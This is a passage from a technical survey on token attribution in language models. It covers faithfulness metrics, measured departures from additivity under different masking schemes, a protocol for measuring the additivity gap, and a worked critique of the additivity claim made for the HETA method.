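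*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from equally good models that rely on different features, so the result matters most when developers retrain a model and expect the explanation to stay the same. It doesn't limit how well scores can describe the masking effects in one fixed language model.

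### Checks that don't add the scores

Many common faithfulness metrics use the scores only to rank tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the target's probability when the analyst removes the highest-ranked tokens, so a larger value is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only those tokens, so a smaller value is better. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes tokens one at a time, in rank order, and records the output at each step. The average fall along this curve, known as AOPC, is a common summary. For an insertion curve, the analyst starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked tokens first.

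These metrics don't require additivity, and they can't detect an error in the sum. For "the Golden Gate", the unmask-one scores, Shapley values and mask-one scores all rank "Gate" first, "Golden" second and "the" third, so each metric gives the same result for all three sets of scores.

Interactions still affect both metrics. The target's probability is about 61% with all three words visible and below 0.1% either without "Gate" or with "Gate" alone. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top word are therefore both about 0.61, which is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency. When the city is named twice, the probability falls from 22% to 14% whether we remove one mention or keep only that mention. Both metrics are then 0.09, which is bad for comprehensiveness but good for sufficiency. The values would have been almost the same if "Golden" had been ranked first in the first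 example, or the other mention of the city in the second.

Soft-NC and Soft-NS are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that don't need a cut-off between important and unimportant tokens. For Soft-NS, the analyst rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps each number in a token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero. Soft-NC uses one minus the score as the probability, so the most important tokens lose the most. Both metrics express the result relative to the effect of setting the whole input to zero. They depend on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order, but neither compares a sum of scores with a measured change.

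Shanklin and colleagues show that any one of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They argue that the metrics test different claims, so the choice should depend on what the user wants to learn from the explanation. On that view, a good deletion curve is enough for finding the most important tokens in a prompt, but reading the scores as nats or adding them up to score a phrase requires a subset check.

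In all these metrics, with or without sums, a masked prompt may be unlike anything the model has seen. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose a check that keeps the text natural. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and ask a second language model to fill the gaps so that the first model changes its answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. The second model should need to replace fewer tokens when the scores are better. In their tests on a fine-tuned Gemma model, integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP needed about as many replacements as a random ranking, while simple gradient sizes often needed fewer. However, the integrated gradients used only five points along the line, so those scores may not have been close to complete.

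### Scores on irrelevant text

Another check uses a prompt whose irrelevant tokens are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hide a short message in a long passage about something else. One message gives "Yin" as the password to the invented "zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After confirming that the model answers correctly, they compute the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system instructions, the message and the question rather than on the distracting text.

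They tested seven attribution methods, mainly on Llama 2 7B. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the score went to irrelevant tokens, often punctuation or frequent words such as "the". The hit ratios fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens. Above 2,000, several methods had hit ratios close to those from giving every token an equal score, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens, irrelevant tokens could receive more than 90% of the score.

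The hit ratio of equal shares also falls with prompt length, so it is a necessary comparison. If 100 tokens are relevant, equal shares have a hit ratio of 10% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a prompt of 10,000. A method that puts 90% of its score on irrelevant text in the longer prompt does badly, but its hit ratio of 10% is still ten times that of equal shares.

The hit ratio can also be low when the ranking is perfect, because small errors on many irrelevant tokens can add up to more than the scores of the relevant ones in a long prompt. Suppose that each of 100 relevant tokens scores 0.1 nats and each of 3,900 irrelevant tokens scores 0.01. Every relevant token then ranks above every irrelevant one, and a deletion curve would look excellent. But the irrelevant scores sum to 39 nats and the relevant scores to 10, so the hit ratio is about 20%.

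The hit ratio normalizes the scores to sum to one, so it can't show whether they match the total change. It also relies on the distracting text having no effect on the answer, but those tokens take up attention and might make the message harder to find. The subset check can test this directly by masking all the distracting tokens together, which takes one more forward pass. Their scores should sum to the resulting drop in log-likelihood.

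## Measured departures from additivity in language models, and the effect of the mask

Several studies have tested how well a sum of scores predicts a language model's output when many parts of its context are missing. Most hide random parts of the context, fit an additive model to the outputs, and measure how well it predicts further outputs. None covered here reports the additivity gap itself for a current large model. On question answering, additive scores often rank the effects of removals well, but in the most detailed measurements they left between 47% and 71% of the variation in the log-likelihood unexplained.

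### Linear fits to random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits a context into sentences, keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, and computes the probability of the model's original response given what remains. After 32 to 256 runs, it fits a linear model that predicts the log odds of the response from which sentences were kept. It fits this model with LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unimportant sentences to zero, and uses the weights as attribution scores. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

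In the paper's main example, Llama 3 8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. In a fit to 32 runs, two of these sentences matter. The outputs fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting the two sentences, and the effect of deleting both is about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

The larger tests used Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from two question-answering datasets and a news summarization dataset. The linear fit had a higher linear datamodeling score (the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs) than leave-one-out effects, attention weights, gradient sizes and text similarity. A smaller test on Llama 3 70B, with 32 runs per example, gave the same result. Because the score compares only rankings, these results don't put an upper bound on the gap in nats.

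On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, the scores were lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted words instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, which makes a sparse fit less suitable, and that words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same kind of fit to tokens, explains that log odds can take any value and so suit a linear model better than probabilities. The choice between log odds and log-likelihood matters less for long responses than for short ones, because a whole paragraph usually has a very low probability, and the two are almost the same when the probability is low. They differ by only 0.1 nats for a response with a probability of 10%, but by 2.3 nats at 90%.

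### How a linear fit relates to the gap

With random masks that hide each token half the time, the best linear fit gives each token its average effect over all subsets of the other tokens. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. An interaction $m(S)$ contributes to a token's effect only when the other $|S|-1$ tokens in $S$ are visible, which happens in one out of every $2^{|S|-1}$ subsets. The scores are therefore

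$$a_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{2^{|S|-1}},$$

and their additivity gap is

$$\big[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big] - \sum_i a_i = \sum_{|S| \ge 2}\left(1 - \frac{|S|}{2^{|S|-1}}\right) m(S).$$

The weight in brackets is zero for pairs, one quarter for triples and one half for sets of four. So if only pairs interact, the scores from a linear fit sum exactly to the total change, however strong the interactions are. For "the Golden Gate", the fit gives scores of 0.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to the total change of 8.5 nats, but the fit explains only 84% of the variance over the eight subsets.

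A linear fit can also explain nearly all the variance while its scores fail to sum to the total change in log-likelihood. Suppose that each of 20 tokens adds 0.5 nats and that another 10 nats appear only when all 20 are visible. The linear fit explains more than 99.9% of the variance, because a random mask almost never leaves every token visible, but its scores sum to about 10 nats, half of the total change. The gap depends on the log-likelihoods for the full context and the all-masked baseline, and random masks very rarely include either one.

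Other methods choose masks closer to the full context. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, propose a linear fit that deletes only a few units at a time and needs about five or ten runs per unit. When the model's probabilities are available, they prefer to use the average log-probability per response token as the output. If such a fit deletes only one unit at a time, includes the full context and has no penalty on the weights, it gives the mask-one effects. In the earlier idiom example, the four words of "raining cats and dogs" add 6 nats only when all are visible. The scores sum to 24 with single deletions and to 3 with uniformly random masks, so a linear fit's sum means little unless we know which masks produced it.

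### Fits with and without interactions

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) compare linear fits with fits that include interactions, which makes their numbers the most useful for judging additivity. For two question-answering datasets, they used Llama 3.2 3B, replaced masked words or sentences with an "[UNK]" placeholder, and measured the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer. For film reviews, they used DistilBERT, a small classifier, and measured the logit of the positive class. They fitted each method to about 16,000 to 43,000 masked inputs per example, depending on length, and tested it on 10,000 random masks.

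The next table gives the average $R^2$, which is the share of the variance in the outputs that a fit explains.

| Dataset and unit | Number of units | Linear fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| | 64–127 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
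| | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The mask determines the model's output, so whatever the best linear fit misses must come from interactions. There were also far more masks than scores to fit, so the linear fit itself should have little error. Interactions therefore account for roughly half to 70% of the variance on the two question-answering datasets. SPEX finds only some of them. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it raises the explained share of the variance from 0.44 to just 0.48, perhaps because the rest is spread over many small interactions.

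For the shortest inputs, Kang and colleagues could also fit every interaction up to a chosen size. On HotpotQA contexts of 8 to 15 sentences, the share of variance explained rose from 0.38 with single sentences to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, adding pairs raised it from 0.84 to 0.96. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two or three sentences, which may explain why larger sets helped there. Methods that correct only for pairs, including those based on the Hessian, would miss more than a third of the variance in these HotpotQA contexts.

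Length has no consistent effect on the linear fit, which gets worse for longer film reviews but somewhat better for longer HotpotQA contexts and DROP passages. Some of this may be chance, because each length group contains different examples, often only about 20. Sentences in HotpotQA look more additive than words in DROP at similar numbers of units (0.53 against 0.30 for 64 to 127 units). The model and mask are the same, but the questions are different. A proper comparison would score the same prompts by sentence and by word, which none of these studies does.

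Kang and colleagues' HotpotQA results look much less favourable to additivity than those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who also removed sentences from that dataset. But the two studies used different models, masks, output scales and metrics. Kang and colleagues also asked for the shortest possible answers, and the log-likelihood levels off once a short answer is nearly certain. The published results don't show which of these differences matters most.

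Shapley values had much lower $R^2$ than the linear fits. Their $R^2$ was often negative, meaning they predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, the average $R^2$ was −17.31. Kang and colleagues attribute this to Shapley values being designed to match the total, not every masked output. Sampling error probably adds to the problem in long texts.

### How SPEX finds the interactions

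A hundred units have about 160,000 triples and 75 million sets of five, so SPEX needs a way to find the important sets without testing each one. It starts by rewriting the subset table as a Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ is added if an even number of the tokens in $T$ are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. The method assumes that only a few coefficients are large.

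The masks come in three groups. Each group is structured so that the coefficients are summed into 256 bins, and since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. To identify the tokens in that coefficient's set, SPEX repeats the measurement with a fixed pattern of tokens switched from visible to masked or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if its set includes an odd number of the switched tokens. After several patterns, the sequence of signs identifies the set, as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from its bin in each group, which often leaves other large coefficients alone in their bins, and repeats the search.

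The token interactions follow from the coefficients:

$$m(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S).$$

The factor doubles with each token in the set, reaching 32 for a set of five, so small errors in the coefficients can become large errors in the interactions. SPEX is therefore better at predicting the outputs for random masks than at estimating the interactions that make up the additivity gap.

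In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a set of many tokens has a large Fourier coefficient, the subsets with one token removed usually do too. In 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of those subsets. Decision trees learn such patterns well because each further split adds one feature to those already used. Butler and colleagues therefore train many small trees to predict the language model's outputs and read the Fourier coefficients off the trees.

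For an input of $n$ units, Butler and colleagues use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or at most about 5,300 for 100 units. They tested on 1,000 further masks per example, on the same three text datasets and one of captioned images. ProxySPEX explained about 15% to 25% more than a LASSO fit. As the number of masks grew, the LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving. This is good evidence that the linear fit's errors come from interactions rather than too few masks. ProxySPEX works less well when a large interaction has no large subsets, as they confirmed with artificial functions.

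An interaction found in a model's outputs may not match how people would combine the same facts. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX recovered more of the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for HotpotQA answers than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an assessment of several explanation methods, objects that the annotators marked individual items, not combinations. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

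### Interactions measured in 2026

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured AND and OR interactions in 50 open language models. They masked words in multiple-choice questions and their answer options, left the rest of the prompt visible, and recorded the log odds of the correct answer's token. They ran every possible mask, so a question with 13 words requires 8,192 runs and gives 16,384 interactions. The full set of interactions always reproduces the outputs exactly, but the largest 3% to 5% were enough to closely approximate the outputs for all the masks. For 13 words, 3% is about 490 numbers, while an additive model has 14 (one per word and one for the baseline).

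The interactions also changed with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Some of this instability may arise because the division between AND and OR interactions isn't unique. Still, a gap that is small with one prompt template may not be small with another.

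Two other papers from 2026 measure interactions without reporting how well additive scores fit. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* computes pairwise token interactions in eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It tests whether the largest interactions match pairs that people marked, for example in a question about whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. This test shows whether the ranking of pairs makes sense, but not how much of the total change their interactions account for.

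*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five components of the instructions and tools around a language model and tests all 32 combinations. It finds 183 cases in which a component helped more when others were present. The way components interfered with one another also reversed between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. These components are much larger than tokens, and the output is task performance rather than log-likelihood, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that interactions measured in a small model carry over to a large one.

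### How the mask sets the baseline

No common masking scheme computes the target's unconditional log-probability, meaning the logarithm of its probability averaged over all the contexts in which it might appear. The all-masked log-likelihood therefore shouldn't be read as that quantity, nor the total change as a measure of how much this particular context favours the target compared with a typical one.

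With zero embeddings, the baseline can be unrelated to how common the target is. If a model has no bias terms and adds no position vectors to its embeddings, and we mask every token including the start token, then every layer maps zeros to zeros. All the logits are therefore zero, and every token has the same probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the log-likelihood is −11.8 nats for both "the" and "Bridge". If the start token stays visible, attention can carry information from it to the masked positions, and the baseline no longer has such a simple value.

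Even in a very simple model, the probability at the mean embedding can differ from the unconditional probability, which is the average of the output probabilities over all contexts. Suppose the log odds of the target are 2 in half of all contexts and −6 in the other half, and change linearly with the embedding. At the mean embedding, the log odds are −2 and the probability is 12%, but the average probability over the two kinds of context is 44%. A prompt made of mean embeddings also repeats one unfamiliar vector at every position, which a model wouldn't encounter in ordinary text.

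Placeholder tokens have a clear meaning only for models trained to use them. BERT and similar models learn to fill in a special mask token, so their output for a partly masked sentence reflects that training. Most text-generating models have no such token. If a tokenizer has no "[UNK]" token, it splits the placeholder into ordinary text fragments, which makes the prompt longer. The baseline is then the probability of the answer after a passage that only repeats this odd string.

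Deletion comes closest to removing the context, but it changes the positions of the remaining tokens. If we delete everything except the start token, the baseline is the probability that a document begins with the target. This differs from an average over all contexts because some words are much more common at the start of a text. The studies by Cohen-Wang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues keep the question visible in every run. Their baseline is therefore the probability of the answer given the question and what the model learned in training, which can be high for a well-known fact.

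Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The effect of the third sentence therefore depends on whether the second is present, an interaction that the deletion partly causes.

Small implementation choices can also cause departures from additivity. For HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remains. If the title adds 1 nat and the document has four sentences, each sentence's unmask-one effect includes that nat, so the sum counts it four times.

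Blocked attention leaves every token in place but prevents later positions from attending to the masked ones. The block must apply to all later positions in every layer, or an intermediate token can pick up information from the masked token and pass it on. Blocking attention also can't mask the last token of the context. In "the Golden Gate", the model predicts "Bridge" at the position of "Gate", where the embedding of "Gate" enters the computation without attention. Visible tokens after the context, such as the start of the model's reply, avoid this problem. In the baseline, the reply then begins at position 500, say, with no visible token before it except the start token.

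### How a different baseline changes the gap

The unmask-one gap is extremely sensitive to the baseline. Rearranging its definition for $n$ tokens gives

$$v(N) - \sum_i v(\{i\}) + (n-1)\,v(\varnothing).$$

If the all-masked log-likelihood rises by 0.1 nats and the other log-likelihoods stay the same, the total change falls by 0.1 nats. In a 100-token prompt, the gap for effects measured from the all-masked baseline rises by 9.9 nats. The mask-one gap changes by only 0.1 nats, because mask-one effects don't use that baseline.

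The next table repeats the "Golden Gate" example with a baseline of −11.8 nats instead of −9.0. The other seven log-likelihoods stay the same.

| | Baseline of −9.0 | Baseline of −11.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Sum of unmask-one effects | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Unmask-one gap | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| Sum of mask-one effects | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Mask-one gap | −5.0 | −2.2 |

With the new baseline, there are more interactions than before, but the unmask-one effects look almost additive because the new negative interactions cancel most of the positive ones. "The" now has an interaction of −2.8 with each of the other words, because restoring any single word recovers the same 2.8 nats from the unusual all-masked prompt. A real change of mask would also alter the prompts with one or two visible words. If it shifted the baseline and all the single-token prompts by the same amount, the gap would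 change by only that amount.

### Prompts unlike the training data

When a masked prompt is unfamiliar, the model's output partly reflects its response to damaged text. A systematic shift caused by this is called missingness bias, and it can create interactions among unrelated tokens. Suppose a model stops answering normally whenever placeholders replace at least half of a 20-word passage, which lowers the log-likelihood by 5 nats no matter which words are missing. Masking any single word then has no effect, but masking all of them lowers the log-likelihood by 5 nats, so the additivity gap is the full 5 nats.

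The problem is worst for the masks that researchers use most in linear fits. A random mask replaces about 250 words of a 500-word DROP passage. The $R^2$ values of Kang and colleagues therefore measure additivity on heavily damaged passages, where the model may be more or less additive than on nearly complete ones. Removing whole sentences usually leaves readable text, which could be another reason why sentences look more additive than words.

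In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that when inputs fall outside the training distribution, a model's random starting weights can unintentionally influence the explanation. They compared several ways of removing tokens, found that some produce more unusual inputs than others, and proposed including masked inputs in training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar took a similar approach in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models on randomly masked text so that masked inputs would no longer be unusual, and used statistical tests to check this on 16 datasets. Fine-tuning makes the masked outputs more trustworthy, but they come from the fine-tuned model, whose token interactions may differ from the original's.

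Bau Lab's notes describe two other responses. ROAR, a benchmark for image models, takes the features that a method ranks highest, removes them from the training data, and trains a new model without them. This avoids unusual inputs but requires a new training run for each test, which is impractical for a large language model. ReAGent replaces a token with plausible alternatives from another language model. The text stays natural, but each replacement adds new information. For example, replacing "Golden" with "Main" supplies evidence for "Street" more than it removes evidence for "Bridge".

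Kang and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B about a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The prompt ended with an irrelevant sentence saying that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Over 1,000 trials, the model answered correctly 11.8% of the time with this sentence and 20.8% without it. The difference is unlikely to be missingness bias, since the shorter prompt is ordinary English.

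### A protocol for measuring the gap

The following steps measure the additivity gap for one prompt and show how far the result depends on the mask.

1. Choose the target, the units (tokens, words or sentences) and one masking scheme. Keep the start token, the prompt template and any earlier answer tokens visible in every run, and use natural logarithms so that the results are in nats.
2. Compute the log-likelihood with the full context and at the all-masked baseline. Run both several times with different batch sizes to see how much they vary numerically. In a prompt of 500 tokens, an error of 0.01 nats in the baseline shifts the unmask-one gap by about 5 nats, so high numerical precision is worth the extra computation here.
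3. Restore each unit alone, then mask each unit alone. For $n$ units, this brings the total to $2n + 2$ runs. Report the total change, both sums and both gaps. If the two gaps aren't equal and opposite, some interactions involve three or more units.
4. Mask random subsets of several sizes, from a few units to nearly all of them. Fit additive scores to most of these runs, with many more runs than units, and test the fit on the rest. Report the typical error in nats as well as $R^2$, separately for each size.
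5. Repeat the comparison using the log odds of the target against its main competitor. If the gap mostly disappears, the output softmax probably caused it. If it remains, the interactions come from earlier layers.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second masking scheme, such as deletion after a placeholder. For placeholders, also mask different amounts of text that should be irrelevant to the target. If the log-likelihood changes with the amount alone, missingness bias is contributing to the gap.
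7. Use many prompts and at least two templates, and report the spread of the gaps as well as their average, since positive and negative gaps can cancel. Give each gap in nats beside its total change. A ratio of the two can become very large when the total change is close to zero.

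## The additivity claim of Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution, examined

Pramanik and colleagues (ICLR 2026) state that HETA's scores sum approximately to the total change in log-likelihood when tokens barely interact. This claim is false as stated, because the scores can miss almost all of the total change even when the tokens don't interact at all. HETA may still rank tokens well, since a ranking doesn't depend on what the scores sum to.

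### How HETA scores a token

HETA computes three numbers for each context token. The first is a gate, $M_i$, which estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the target's position through attention. It uses attention rollout, a technique that multiplies attention weights from layer to layer to follow indirect routes. HETA keeps only the routes that end at the target's position and weights them by the size of what each head passes on:

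$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l,h} \Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)\,\big\|V_i^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)}\big\|_1.$$

Here $\Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)$ is the rollout from token $i$ to the target position $T$ for head $h$ in layer $l$, $V_i$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The constant $Z$ makes the gates sum to one over the tokens.

Pramanik and colleagues call this a causal gate and prove that a token with no route to the target gets a score of zero. But softmax attention gives every visible token a weight above zero, so every context token in an ordinary decoder has a route, and in practice the gate weights tokens without filtering any out.

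The second number is a curvature score, $S_i$. HETA takes the Hessian $H$ of the target's log-likelihood at the full prompt and multiplies it by random vectors $r_k$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\|\Pi_i H\,(\Pi_i r_k)\big\|_1.$$

The operator $\Pi_i$ keeps the entries that belong to token $i$ and discards the rest, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values.

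The third number, $I_i$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with the full context and its predictions with token $i$ masked. It measures how much masking the token changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The final score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

where the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can't be negative. The main experiments set both to 0.5.

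The two terms in the brackets have different units. KL divergence is in nats, but $S_i$ is a sum of second derivatives, and HETA doesn't multiply it by the distance the embedding moves under masking. If someone doubled all of a model's embeddings and adjusted its first layer to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, but every $S_i$ would fall to a quarter of its value. The relative weight that $\beta = 0.5$ gives the two terms therefore depends on the scale of the model's embeddings.

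### KL divergence as a token score

Let $p_c$ be the probability of candidate $c$ with the full context and $q_c$ its probability with token $i$ masked. Then

$$I_i = \sum_c p_c\,(\log p_c - \log q_c).$$

Each bracket is the mask-one effect of token $i$ on one candidate. The KL divergence is the average of these effects, weighted by the candidates' probabilities in the full context. The target is one of the candidates, so its mask-one effect can be very different from the average. The next table gives three invented cases with two candidates each.

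| Target's probability, full context | With the token masked | Mask-one effect (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.10 | 0.33 |

The two measures nearly agree when the model is almost certain of the target. When the target is unlikely, the KL divergence can be a hundredth of the mask-one effect. In the last row, the token makes the target less likely but still gets a positive score, because KL divergence is never negative. With three or more candidates, a token can also get a high score by shifting probability among the other candidates, even if the target's probability doesn't change.

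Pramanik and colleagues also define an "envelope", which replaces the KL divergence with the mask-one effect, or with zero if that effect is negative. The envelope is an upper limit on the score if the KL divergence is no larger than its replacement, a condition they say they verified empirically. The condition can't hold for a token like the one in the last row, where the KL divergence is 0.33 and its replacement is zero.

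Like other scores that mask one token at a time, the KL term can also miss redundant text, such as a city named twice. Pramanik and colleagues criticize ContextCite for being sensitive to redundancy, but ContextCite's random masks at least hide both mentions some of the time.

### The claim

In the notation used earlier, where $X$ is the full prompt, $X_0$ the all-masked baseline and $D_i$ the change in token $i$'s embedding, equation 6 of the HETA paper is

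$$\sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i \approx g(X) - g(X_0).$$

Pramanik and colleagues give two conditions for it. The log-likelihood $g$ must be close to its first- or second-order Taylor approximation around the baseline, and the off-diagonal Hessian blocks must be negligible. They then bound the error:

$$\Big|\sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i - \big[g(X) - g(X_0)\big]\Big| \le \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j}\|D_i\|\,\|H_{ij}\|\,\|D_j\| + O(\|D\|^3).$$

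The last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the distance between the baseline and the full prompt.

Two other versions of the work, both titled *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, make the same claim with the same equation and bound. One is a 2026 workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, which calls the method HEAT. The other is an undated anonymous manuscript.

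As the earlier expansion showed, the right side of the bound is correct for unmask-one effects, each of which is $\nabla_i^\top D_i + \tfrac12 D_i^\top H_{ii} D_i$ to second order. But HETA's scores are not unmask-one effects, and the paper does not connect the two. HETA omits the gradient term, $\nabla_i^\top D_i$. Its curvature score replaces the second-order term with a sum of absolute values, measured at the full prompt instead of the baseline. Its KL term also starts from the full prompt.

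The additivity claim can't hold in general. HETA's scores are never negative, so they can't sum to the total change when the context makes the target less likely. Also, doubling both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ doubles every score without changing the model, so the sum can match the total change for at most one overall scale of the weights, unless the sum and the total change are both zero.

Pramanik and colleagues also say that the gate and the curvature term reduce the effect of interactions in practice. Both change the scores, but they don't change the interactions, which are a property of the model.

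### A model with no curvature

Suppose a prompt has two context tokens, each represented by one number that is 0 when the token is masked and 1 when it is visible. There are two possible next tokens, and the target's log-likelihood is

$$g = -3 + x_1 + x_2.$$

The log-likelihood is −3 with both tokens masked, −2 with either one visible and −1 with both visible. The function is a plane, so its entire Hessian and all higher derivatives are zero everywhere. The tokens are additive over every subset, and the right side of HETA's bound is zero. The scores should therefore sum to the total change of 2 nats.

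To compute them, note that masking either token lowers the target's probability from $e^{-1} = 0.368$ to $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The KL divergence is

$$0.368 \times 1 + 0.632 \times \log\frac{0.632}{0.865} = 0.17.$$

The curvature scores are zero. With gates of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.5$, each token's score is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.17 = 0.042$. The scores sum to about 0.085 nats, or 4% of the total change.

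The cubic term in the bound can't account for the missing 1.9 nats, because it depends on third derivatives, which are zero here. It would also have to shrink a thousandfold when the step shrinks tenfold. The next table shows the results when each token adds 0.1 nats instead of 1, and when the prompt has 100 such tokens. In every row, the log-likelihood with the full context is −1 and the gates are equal.

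| Context tokens | Each token adds | Total change | KL divergence per token | Sum of HETA scores | $\gamma$ needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 | 74 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 | 3,700 |

From the first row to the second, the total change falls by a factor of 10 and the sum of the scores by a factor of about 60. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in log-likelihood, so HETA's scores sum to an even smaller share of the total change when that change is small.

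The third row shows the gate's effect. Because the gates sum to one, HETA's scores add up to a weighted average of the $\beta S_i + \gamma I_i$ terms, not their sum. Going from 2 tokens to 100 raises the total change from 0.2 to 10 nats but leaves the sum of the HETA scores unchanged.

By default, HETA splits long prompts into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, makes the gates sum to one within each window, and then averages over the windows that contain each token. Uniform gates would sum to 4 in a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The sum of the scores therefore also depends on the window size.

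### The missing assumption

Equation 6 needs one more condition, which is that the scores approximate the unmask-one effects, at least in total. Let $u_i$ be the unmask-one effect of token $i$. The bound then becomes

$$\Big|\sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i - \big[g(X) - g(X_0)\big]\Big| \le \Big|\sum_i (\mathrm{Attr}_i - u_i)\Big| + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j}\|D_i\|\,\|H_{ij}\|\,\|D_j\| + O(\|D\|^3).$$

In the two-token example, the new first term is 1.9 nats, which is the whole error.

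Elsewhere in their theory, Pramanik and colleagues do assume that each KL divergence is close to the token's mask-one effect. Even if the two were equal, the gate would prevent the scores from adding up. In the two-token example, both mask-one effects are 1 nat, so with $\gamma = 1$ the scores would sum to 1 instead of 2. With equal gates, the scores would add up only if $\gamma$ equaled the number of tokens.

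Rescaling all the scores so that they sum to the total change would make equation 6 true by construction but would add no information about the model.

### Which parts of the Hessian the scores use

Pramanik and colleagues describe the curvature score as capturing interactions between tokens, but the formula in their method excludes them. The random vector is zero outside token $i$'s entries, and $\Pi_i$ discards the other tokens' entries from the Hessian-vector product, so only the diagonal block $H_{ii}$ remains. They define $S_i$ differently in their appendix, as the sum of the absolute values in all of token $i$'s rows, which include the off-diagonal blocks.

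The earlier function $2a_1 + b_2 - a_2^2 + 3a_1b_1$ shows the difference. Token A's Hessian rows contain a −2 in its own block and a 3 in the block it shares with token B. The method's formula gives curvature scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, while the appendix's definition gives 5 and 3. Neither pair matches the unmask-one effects, which are 1 each. The −2 lowers the output by 1 when A is unmasked, but it raises A's curvature score.

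Averaging over more random vectors doesn't recover even the diagonal part of the appendix's definition, because positive and negative terms within each row partly cancel before the method takes the absolute value. For a row of 4,096 entries of equal size, the average result is about 1/80 of the sum of their absolute values.

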